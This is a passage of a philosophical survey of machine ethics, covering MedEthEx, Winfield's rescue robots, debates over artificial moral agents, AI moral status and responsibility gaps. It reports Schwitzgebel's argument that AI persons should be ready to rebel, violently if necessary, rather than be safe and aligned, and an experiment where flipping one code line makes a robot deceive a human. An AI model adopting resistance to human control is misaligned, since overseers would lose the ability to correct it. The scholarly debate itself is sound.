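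The Andersons first tried the top-down method. Their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, recommends whichever action produces the greatest net pleasure. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products for each action.

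Suppose the roofing firm asked Jeremy whether to keep laying tiles above an open pavement before the storm. Carrying on would very likely please the householder a great deal (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). A falling tile would be very unpleasant for a passer-by but is not very likely (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4), so the total is 1.2. Stopping might annoy the householder somewhat (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5) and would make no difference to the passer-by, so Jeremy would recommend carrying on. No result can score below −2, so a fractured skull counts for no more than any other very unpleasant experience.

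The Andersons themselves object to the theory, and a finer scale would not remove that objection. Utilitarianism of this kind can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong.

If a machine learns moral judgement from examples, engineers don't have to choose a moral theory, but it may be hard to find out how the resulting program reaches its decisions. Wallach and Allen think combining explicit principles with learning is the most promising approach. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for instance, designed a controller for military robots that starts with the rules of war as fixed constraints. A second module can tighten those constraints based on the results of the robot's actions.

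### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The Andersons' best-known program, MedEthEx, is also a mixture, taking its duties from moral theory and learning from cases how to rank them. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several prima facie duties, each of which we should try to satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides it. He left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. Anderson and colleagues thought this would let anyone rationalise whatever he wanted to do, so they looked for a procedure for settling them.

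They chose a single dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommends. Should she try again to change his mind or accept his decision? Three duties bear on the answer: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

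Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. By refusing, the patient may suffer no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may lose no benefit, some benefit or a great deal. With two levels of autonomy, that makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them.

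| What the patient refuses, and why | Preventing harm: try again / accept | Doing good: try again / accept | Autonomy: try again / accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
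| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The team took the right answers from its ethicist and a book on making medical decisions for other people. It also gave MedEthEx four wrong examples, made by swapping the two actions in each case. The program then used a technique called inductive logic programming to search for conditions, based on the differences between the two actions' scores, that fitted all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. One condition it found is that an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm and at most 2 points worse for autonomy, whatever its score for doing good.

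Suppose a patient outside the training set refuses a clean dressing because his painkillers have muddled him. Without it, the wound will probably become mildly infected, but the dressing would not otherwise improve his life. Trying again scores 2 points better than accepting his refusal on preventing harm (+1 against −1) and 2 points worse on autonomy (−1 against +1). These scores meet the condition, so the nurse should try again.

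The rule is that a health care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit, and otherwise accept it. By this rule, she should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and challenge it in the other 7.

This is a sensible rule, and she can read it, disagree with it and explain it to the patient's family. But a person still has to do the hardest part, which is judging whether the man with the growth on his face is depressed or has accepted his appearance. Once she has entered a 1 or a 2 for autonomy, the program only has to subtract. The scores also cover only the patient, so MedEthEx would give the same advice even if the man who refused the antibiotic had an infection that could kill his children.

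Anderson and colleagues presented MedEthEx as an adviser partly because people can give an adviser the facts it needs and decide difficult cases themselves. They planned to extend it to other dilemmas, but it remained an early prototype. A later medical adviser, METHAD, applies principles from the same bioethics textbook but uses weighted links between those principles and facts about the patient, such as whether the patient is an adult.

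### Winfield's rescue robots

Alan Winfield and his colleagues wanted a robot to act on its own predictions. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole in the floor. Robot A had to cross the arena. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole.

Every half second, a program the team called a consequence engine simulated about 30 actions A could take next, each up to ten seconds into the future. It estimated how dangerous each action would be for A and for H. Winfield and colleagues explain the principle with a simpler example, in which 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

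| What the robot does | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Goes straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Goes ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person, so here it goes right and bumps into her.

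Alone in the arena, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A drove into its path in every run, and H swerved away. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58 percent of the time and both 9 percent of the time. It saved neither in about 42 percent of the runs, although it had always saved H when H2 was absent.

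In one of the failures, A had no basis for choosing between the two robots, tried to rescue both, and reached neither in time. Many of its successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so A sometimes detected danger to one of them first and went to help it.

Formosa and Ryan report a criticism by Keith Miller and two colleagues, who say that a more capable robot would have solved the problem but a more ethical one would not. A faster robot would certainly have saved more. But an instruction to choose one of the two at random and stick with it would also have saved more, without making the robot any faster. That instruction embodies a moral judgement that saving either is better than saving neither. The judgement is the engineer's, however, and a robot needs no moral understanding to follow the instruction.

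Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, calls the robot "minimally ethical" and says that an ethicist might not accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes it as attending to one kind of moral consideration, consequences. Even to assess consequences, the robot relied on an overhead tracking system to locate everyone and a laptop to run the simulation. The rescues also depended on H swerving when A got in its way, which a person looking at her phone might not do.

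Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups, the Andersons and Winfield's own, that had given actual robots even limited moral principles.

### Changing one line

A robot that predicts what will hurt people can also use the prediction to hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid Nao robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human and had to choose between two buttons. The other robot, the assistant, had the correct answer. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and its software was written on the assumption that the player would go wherever it pointed.

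The assistant scored each predicted outcome by how far someone would end up from the wrong button. For a distance of d metres, the score was 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), which is about 0.08 for someone standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for someone a metre away. The ethical version used only the human's score. When she walked towards the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

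Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that determined whose score the robot used. When the robot used its own score instead of hers, it went to the winning button itself and ignored her. When they put a minus sign in front of her score, the robot selected −0.08 over −1, so it acted to make her lose. It pointed to the other button if she approached the correct one, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one.

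Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that robots need regulation backed by law. They consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it can operate, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

The danger in the experiment comes from the ability to predict what people want and how they will respond, so it does not show that ethical rules make a robot dangerous. A dishonest manufacturer could build the same ability without any ethical purpose. But the experiment is a reason not to add this ability where a simpler device would do. For example, a sensor could stop the roofing robot whenever a person is below. If someone reversed the sensor, the robot would work only above people, which would be dangerous, but it could not lure them there.

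### Models trained on written values

MedEthEx and the rescue robot, now historical examples, each handled only one problem. Developers of general-purpose language models instead write down in ordinary language how a model should behave and train it to behave that way. Anthropic publishes a document of this kind, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. In the method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and the company trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and the company used those comparisons for further training.

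This combines the two older methods on a much larger scale. People choose the principles, and the model learns from a vast number of examples how to apply them. It can answer questions about the patient with the growth on his face without anyone first turning his depression into a number. Formosa and Ryan would count a neural network that had learned from ethical examples and could adjust to new situations as at least potentially an explicit ethical agent. This is Moor's term for a machine that uses ethical information to work out what should be done.

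The developers have lost a rule they can check. Anyone can work through all 18 of MedEthEx's cases by hand, but a written constitution describes what a company wants from its model, and only tests can show how far the model complies. A fair test of the medical dilemma would vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's name or the order of the options, and details that should, such as whether he understood the diagnosis. It would also have to check what the model does when it has a task to complete, because a model that explains the patient's rights very well might still book the surgery.

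### Are there good reasons to build artificial moral agents?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think machine ethicists have never justified building moral judgement into machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they define an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally, beyond questions of safety and security, without human input at the time. They examine seven reasons for building one and reject them all. Formosa and Ryan defend giving machines moral judgement, though not every machine.

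Some machine ethicists say that artificial moral agents are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally serious place without having a moral role. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be describing a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. Similarly, care homes use therapy dogs without expecting them to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan accept this for Corti and for toasters, but not for self-driving cars, which may have to brake or swerve before a person could take over. Their example shows that some machines would need to choose if people used them, but it does not make those machines inevitable, since people could decide not to use them.

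The most important reason is preventing harm. Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody has suggested giving either a conscience. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that if "moral" only means "safe", manufacturers should say "safe", because the other word invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan answer with three kinds of case in which they think safety is not enough:

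- The machine could prevent a harm that it did not cause. A safe robot will not push you into a river, but it will not pull you out either.
- Protecting one person endangers another, as when a car can only choose whom to hit or a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters. A robot that cared only about safety might keep pressing a patient to take tablets that he has every right to refuse.

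These cases are real, but not all of them require a machine to make its own judgements. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this will maximise happiness. They call it a simple artificial moral agent. An engineer could write the same instruction to reduce expected injuries and call it a safety feature. Either way, people made the moral judgement in advance, and the car only counts pedestrians and follows the rule. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call a fixed rule. The more serious disagreement is about how much a machine should interpret for itself when its designers have not settled the answer.

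Some argue that a robot too complicated for engineers to predict needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where it works. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's next move, but it could do no harm because it could only play the board game Go. Robbins later called this approach envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't knock anyone over as a humanoid robot at the sink might. Self-driving cars would be confined to special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside the zones would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down or an animal could get into a zone.

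They are probably right about cars, whose usefulness depends on going where people are. With a roofing robot, however, barriers and tape will keep most people off the pavement below, and this costs much less than teaching the robot to reason about them. Moral competence also does not make a robot predictable, since an unpredictable robot may interpret its moral principles unpredictably too.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins similarly find it inconsistent to justify moral machines by saying both that machines are unpredictable and that people will trust them. They also ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process, and recommend openness, codes of conduct and certification. Formosa and Ryan reply that people can trust all three, but concede that moral reasoning may reduce one kind of trust. For example, a weapon with ethical constraints might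 not explode if it detects a child, whereas a simple bomb reliably would. A care robot might also deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust does not count for or against such machines in general.

Some also hope that a moral machine could refuse to help with wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Formosa and Ryan see this as an objection to the simple device, because a car with moral judgement might at least consider her reasons. But the car would first have to find out what they were, and a drunk driver who was merely in a hurry could tell it the same story. An emergency override that alerts the police might help her more. It would also let some drunk drivers onto the road, so the designers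 would have to weigh the risks before selling the car.

One argument for building moral judgement into machines is that they might be better at morality than we are. They do not get tired or angry, and Arkin argues that military robots would not rape or pillage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling machines "better" assumes that there are moral truths and that we can know them. They add that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a driver in a sudden emergency acts on instinct, while a self-driving car has time to take moral considerations into account. They think something that functions like emotion might give a machine the same benefits, and that people could keep practising moral judgement in other parts of their lives.

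The objection about moral truth is too broad, because it would also stop us from saying that one human judge was fairer than another. Formosa and Ryan's argument needs only some moral agreement, and they cite the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics as examples. The Andersons accept that their method can learn a rule only as far as the experts agree. The worry about losing skills is harder to answer. A nurse who always follows the program may do just as well on an ordinary day, but she will be less able to notice when someone has scored a frightened patient as calm.

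Finally, building moral machines might teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt it, because emotion, circumstance and evolution shape how people reason, and ethical theories leave much of this out. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons' claim that MedEthEx revealed a principle nobody had stated before. The two sides mean different things by "morality". We learn little from MedEthEx about how nurses think, but it did turn scattered opinions about what they should do into a rule that others can criticise. A philosopher might have found the same rule without a computer, and quickly, since there were only four training cases.

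Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while Formosa and Ryan would decide case by case. The seven arguments support Formosa and Ryan on the narrow point that a few machines will face choices that safety features do not settle. But they also support van Wynsberghe and Robbins in placing the burden of proof on the seller, because a seller who claims that a machine can reason morally is asking people to rely on something much harder to test than a guard or a sensor.

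### When safety engineering is enough

Safety engineering is enough when the machine can always reach, in time, a state that is acceptably safe for everyone. A roofing robot that stops when someone walks below usually meets this condition. It does not have to determine why a passer-by matters, whether she is a child, or what she thinks of the risk.

The approaching storm is a harder case, because stopping work leaves the family with an open roof. But storms usually give some warning, so the robot can stop and alert the foreman, who can close the pavement, send for a tarpaulin or ask the family to move their upstairs belongings out of the way. Formosa and Ryan themselves say moral machines are needed only when passing the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. The "too inefficient" exception is risky, since a firm could use it to avoid paying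 a foreman.

If the machine has to choose and nobody can step in, the designers should first try to write a narrow rule and show it to the people it will affect. A care robot's rule could cover when to remind a patient to take his tablets, when to leave him alone and when to call a nurse. There is a good case for giving the machine broader judgement only when the situations are too varied for such a rule. The manufacturer should then test that judgement on days when the patient is confused, the nurse is busy and the instructions conflict.

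## What would be owed to a machine that is a full moral agent or can suffer

A roofing firm has duties to the people who use its hammers or stand near them, not to the hammers, so it may alter, lend or discard them. Likewise, the manufacturer of a care robot tests the robot's judgement for the patients' sake.

If a robot were a person, the firm would also have duties to the robot. Philosophers use "person" for any being with the full moral status of a normal human adult, whatever its body is made of, so the film character E.T. would be a person. The firm could hire such a robot but not own it. Installing an update to stop it minding the rain would be like secretly drugging a human roofer for the same purpose. Deleting a harmful program without keeping a backup, as Floridi and Sanders suggest, would be killing it if the program were a person.

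The manufacturer would owe the robot even more than the firm did. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) compare a maker's obligations to a parent's, which exceed what we ordinarily owe strangers.

### Machines that feel and machines that judge

A machine could be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Suppose a roofing robot feels pain whenever its motors overheat, but understands no more about right and wrong than a horse does. Nobody should blame it for dropping a tile. But its manufacturer should not have made it feel pain if a temperature reading would have been enough, and the firm using it should let it cool down.

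Suppose a second robot feels nothing, but understands why the people below matter, keeps its promises and can explain what it did. Himma and Véliz think such a robot is impossible. If they are wrong, it is an agent, and the firm can trust it to watch the pavement and can demand an explanation if it doesn't. The firm also has to give it accurate information, enough time and the right to refuse a reckless order. Otherwise, blaming it would be as unfair as blaming a roofer whose employer never supplied a net. Whether people owe this robot anything more, such as not switching it off for good, depends on what gives a being moral status.

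### What would give a machine moral status

The most common view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) assumes this view without claiming to prove it. He contrasts it with the view that consciousness of any kind is enough, using David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", who are conscious but find nothing pleasant or unpleasant. If only sentience counts, a Vulcan has no moral status, since nothing anyone does can make its life feel better or worse. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) also distinguishes consciousness from sentience, and bases moral status on having interests.

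Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base what we would owe a machine on agency instead. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, or roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that a machine could have both powers and feel nothing. Treating such a machine as merely sentient would wrong it, they argue, because we owe persons much more than a favourable balance of pleasure over pain. They note that pigs are universally accepted as sentient, yet this does little to protect them. They also think it hypocritical to demand proof of sentience from a machine when no human could prove their own to every reasonable sceptic.

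Someone who thinks moral status depends on sentience can ask whom we protect by respecting the plans of something that cannot mind if they fail. We do carry out the wishes of the dead, who feel nothing, but perhaps only because they once did. The disagreement affects which precautions manufacturers should take. If sentience is what matters, they should be careful about building anything that might feel pain. If agency is what matters, they should be careful about building anything that can form and revise its own aims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that today's AI agents have the two powers or that later ones will acquire them by accident. If they are right, somebody would have to decide to build an artificial person. They add that such persons would have different needs from ours, partly because they could split into identical copies and merge again. For example, erasing one of forty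 copies may not be the same wrong as murder.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, try to avoid choosing between these accounts. They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from us in any relevant respect, so they would deserve similar consideration. The argument is convincing for a machine that resembles us in every relevant way, but it doesn't help with the robot that judges but feels nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza do assume that human-like status requires at least the potential for conscious experience, a requirement that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny.

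David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh think it is a mistake to search for the property that gives a machine moral status. Gunkel would ask how a machine stands in relation to us rather than what it is. Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through social practices and relations. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) turn this relational view into a scheme for designers and regulators. They think nobody can verify a machine's inner states, so they grade machines by the relationships people form with them.

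| Tier | Typical system | What the relationship requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | A calculator or search engine | The ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1: instrumental relation | A recommendation algorithm that learns a user's preferences | Telling users that it adapts to them, and how |
| 2: affective relation | A chatbot that remembers its user and responds to his moods | Designers answer for the attachment their choices produce |
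| 3: deep bond | A companion sold for friendship, romance or therapy | "Graduated moral consideration" |

The scheme addresses a real problem. In 2023, Italian regulators banned the companion app Replika after users reported emotional dependence and grief. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite a study that found the company had damaged users' mental health by changing the companion's personality. A company should not abruptly change the personality of a companion it sells.

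But this is a duty to the user. Pasandi and Pasandi say that the obligations arise because the relationship is real for the human participant, and they leave open whether the machine is conscious. If the robot with painful motors worked alone on roofs and nobody was fond of it, it would belong in one of the two lowest tiers, while a companion that felt nothing would be in the highest. Yet we can wrong a stray dog that nobody loves. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which a machine's physical body, helpfulness, independent decisions and displays of emotion made people more inclined to grant it moral consideration. We can use this to predict which machines people will want to protect, but a manufacturer could make a machine display emotions it doesn't have. The relational view is therefore a better guide to what makers owe users than to what anyone owes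 a machine.

### Petersen's willing servants

A manufacturer that could build a person might be tempted to build one who loved their work. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended building such people against a consensus that it would be a new form of slavery. He develops the argument in *Designing People to Serve*, where he imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order.

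In Petersen's thought experiment, one button combines a couple's DNA and grows an ordinary baby, which he finds no worse than existing fertility treatments. The next makes a similar person out of metal, and he doubts that the material matters. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, traits that parents already try to instill through upbringing. The last two make a person who loves helping others and a person who loves doing laundry. At several of these steps, Petersen points out that natural selection might one day produce the same sort of person, and that giving birth to them would not be wrong. He also notes that Labrador retrievers were bred to enjoy fetching, but the desire to fetch is still the dog's own.

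Petersen considers three objections to making the launderer:

- *The launderer is not free.* Petersen replies that none of us chose our basic desires. The launderer could reason its way out of wanting to wash clothes, much as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating. If it did, making it continue would be wrong. If the laundry ran out while it still loved the work, we would have to dirty some clothes for it.
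- *Its life is unfulfilling.* Petersen doubts this, and asks who has suffered the wrong. Had we pressed the button for a sculptor, we would have made somebody else, and the launderer would not exist.
- *We would become callous towards people who don't want to serve us.* Petersen thinks we can learn the difference, since we don't assume that everyone likes haggis because some people do.

He admits he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about all this, but he doesn't trust the feeling, because people have so often had similar feelings about those who were merely different from them.

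The comparison with natural selection shows that there need be nothing wrong with the launderer, but its manufacturer may still have done wrong, because the manufacturer chose these desires for profit and natural selection could not. Several critics make objections of this kind. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that designing machines with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (Chomansky 2019) objects that the makers of obedient servants with human-level intelligence would be manipulative.

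### Self-respect and the chance to refuse

Schwitzgebel and Garza take their main counterexample from a Douglas Adams novel in which a talking cow introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and then goes off to shoot itself. The cow consents and is happy, but if its mind is as good as the diners', its life is worth more than their dinner, and it cannot see this. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers and propose that any AI system with human-like moral status should have "an appropriate appreciation of its own value".

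Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their cases harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive joyfully into the Sun to collect data. The data are valuable, and human scientists might accept a similar risk, so the probe doesn't obviously undervalue itself. But its history troubles them. They compare it with a second probe that grows up, meets others with different values, becomes a solar scientist and then chooses the same dive. Unlike the second probe, Sun Probe has had no chance to want something else. They conclude that a machine able to reflect on its values needs time and experience to explore and perhaps change them.

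Petersen could answer that two physically identical probes must be equally free, which repeats the dispute about Mele's Ann and Beth. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, therefore sets aside the machine's history and considers the finished machine. Petersen compared his servants to people who like their jobs. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. A robot could live like this without lacking self-respect. But the cleaner would leave if conditions became bad enough, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it.

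Schwitzgebel calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. A person with self-respect is neither. He thinks machines that were persons should be ready to rebel, violently if necessary, against severe enough oppression. Because such machines would be dangerous, he suggests that it would be simpler to meet this obligation by not making them. He would allow an exception if humanity could survive only by building a machine that was a person but also safe and aligned.

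Schwitzgebel also answers the point that a happy servant would otherwise not exist. Suppose a couple agree to have a child, give it a happy life and kill it painlessly at nine to save money. The child might prefer this to never having lived, but the parents still act wrongly. The example shows that giving someone existence does not excuse everything done to them, though killing a child is much worse than making someone who loves laundry. He accepts that he probably cannot persuade a classical utilitarian, since a world full of delighted servants contains plenty of pleasure and little suffering.

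### A robot that loves dangerous roofs

Petersen would also object to building a roofing robot that is a person and most enjoys working on steep, wet roofs in high wind. He says it would be wrong to design people "to crave tasks that are dangerous for them to do", though he thinks good engineering could often make a robot safe where a human being would not be.

The manufacturer therefore has to ask how dangerous the work is for the robot. Petersen objects if a fall would destroy the robot's only memory, but not if it would only bend a replaceable arm. A nightly backup would solve this problem for the machines Bryson wants people to own, but it is unclear whether restoring a person from last night's copy would save her or replace her with someone similar. Petersen leaves such puzzles about identity aside. In any case, the manufacturer could make the robot enjoy neat rows of tiles instead of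 danger, which would also be safer for people on the pavement below.

Schwitzgebel and Garza would consider what the robot was willing to die for. It might reasonably risk its life to save a child stranded on the roof, but not to keep a householder's carpet dry. The robot would also need to have tried other kinds of work and be able to leave. Even with a storm coming and the roof open, the firm would have to ask the robot to work and accept a refusal.

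Petersen disagrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza about a robot that loves safe roofing and never considers doing anything else. Petersen would permit such a robot, provided that it could stop if it changed its mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza would first give it a real opportunity to change its mind. Their policy is better in this case, because the manufacturer profits from the robot's contentment and so is a poor judge of it. If Petersen is right that the robot would still choose roofing, the manufacturer would lose little beyond the time by first giving it a year to do other things. Refusing to allow the year would suggest that the manufacturer doubts the robot would still choose roofing.

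### When a machine's status is disputed

All of this assumes that people know they are dealing with a person. In practice they may not know, and could make either of two mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine rescuers who let five people die in a fire to save six robots, which turn out to have no experiences. The opposite mistake, treating a machine that is a person as a mere object, could mean slavery or murder. McClelland adds that we could cause suffering on an industrial scale by wrongly assuming that machines feel nothing, while wrongly assuming that they feel would waste resources that could have helped people and animals, and perhaps lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

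Some philosophers think that even a small chance of harming a machine with moral interests calls for a justification. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imaginary digital emulation of a human brain, and argues that those who align her must justify what they do to her even if there is only a 1% chance that she has moral interests. This is more pressing if a company runs many such systems. With a million, the expected number of victims would be 10,000, although the actual number would be either none or a million. But with enough copies, even a one-in-a-billion chance gives a large expected number of victims, so a company cannot use this calculation alone to decide which possibilities to take seriously. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) relies less on small probabilities, arguing that there are good reasons to think some present systems have wellbeing and that lowering it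 without an offsetting benefit would be wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's Design Policy of the Excluded Middle advises against creating machines if it is unclear whether they would deserve human-like consideration. Declining to build such a machine is easier to justify than declining to act in most emergencies, since nothing terrible is likely to happen if nobody builds it. A manufacturer of roofing robots can comply easily, because laying tiles does not seem to require a machine whose moral status is disputed. The policy is much harder for developers of language models to apply. McClelland points out that some people confidently deny that current models are conscious while others are unsure, so people disagree about whether these models are unclear cases at all.

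McClelland proposes that developers instead avoid creating states that would feel good or bad if the machine were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they do not experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, a machine with no states of the relevant kind cannot suffer, and developers can find that out without solving the problem of consciousness.

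McClelland mentions several recent studies relevant to whether AI models have good or bad states. One reports "functional emotions" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it distinguishes from felt emotions. Another treats a model's decisions to leave a chat as evidence of its preferences. A 2025 report by Anthropic describes how two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, tend to end in what look like expressions of meditative bliss. McClelland does not conclude that these models have good or bad states, because they may only have learned to write as if they did, or be playing a part. Whether models have such states is probably easier to investigate than whether they are conscious. But if they do, his policy would count against models already in use. He leaves it to critics to show that useful AI needs such states.

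Another recommendation, from Schwitzgebel and Garza's 2015 paper, is to design AI systems that tend to provoke reactions suited to their actual moral status. A roofing robot should not whimper when it slips unless it can feel pain. If it can, it should have some way to show it, and a manufacturer that trained it to say it was fine when hurt would be concealing harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that this policy requires someone who can assess the machine's status. Until someone can, the paper recommends avoiding interfaces that encourage users to infer feelings from human-like behaviour.

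The remaining option is to take cheap precautions now. McClelland attributes this approach to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who would act once the chance of sentience is "irresponsible to ignore", and to a report led by Robert Long and Jeff Sebo. McClelland objects that nobody can estimate the chance well enough to say which machines are above the threshold. This is a serious objection to expensive measures, but a company does not need a precise estimate to justify steps that cost almost nothing. It could archive a retired model instead of deleting it, or let a chatbot end a conversation with someone who is abusing it. Neither step would put anyone's life at risk. Because even small costs add up over many machines, the company should also pay for research that could show which precautions are unnecessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want that research to cover progress towards the two moral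 powers as well as welfare, since a test for pain would miss a machine that had those powers but felt no pain.

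## Whether autonomous systems leave harms for which nobody is responsible

If a roofing robot that cannot deserve blame injures a passer-by, and the manufacturer and the roofing firm took every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame for her injury. This is a responsibility gap if somebody ought to answer for the injury. If nobody ought to, there is no gap, just as there is none when the wind blows a tile off a sound roof and it hits someone.

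### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term in its title. It begins with how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine does in normal use, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

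No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to save its battery. It discovers that galloping works best, and while running around the apartment it collides with a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it. We can set out the argument in five steps:

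1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so the people who design, sell and use them cannot foresee or control everything they do.
3. Therefore, no person is justly responsible for some of the things these machines do.
4. The machines are not responsible either.
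5. Therefore, nobody is.

Matthias spends most of his paper on how makers lose control of their machines. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct every error. If the program stores its knowledge as readable rules, she can at least inspect them. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, so she can only check it by running tests. If it also keeps learning by trial and error in use, her test results go out of date, and some mistakes are unavoidable because the machine learns by making them. For example, a system that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower has to keep experimenting, because a week-long conference on the 34th floor changes where people want to go.

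He barely argues that the machines are not responsible, because his subject is the human side of the relationship. Few of the replies to him depend on the machines being responsible.

Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases much more common, and that we can't realistically give these machines up. But if the loss of the rover is merely an accident, he needs to explain why the child's injury isn't one too.

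### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error. It has full information and acts for reasons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

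If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. Even if they gave no warning, the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its decisions are theirs. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

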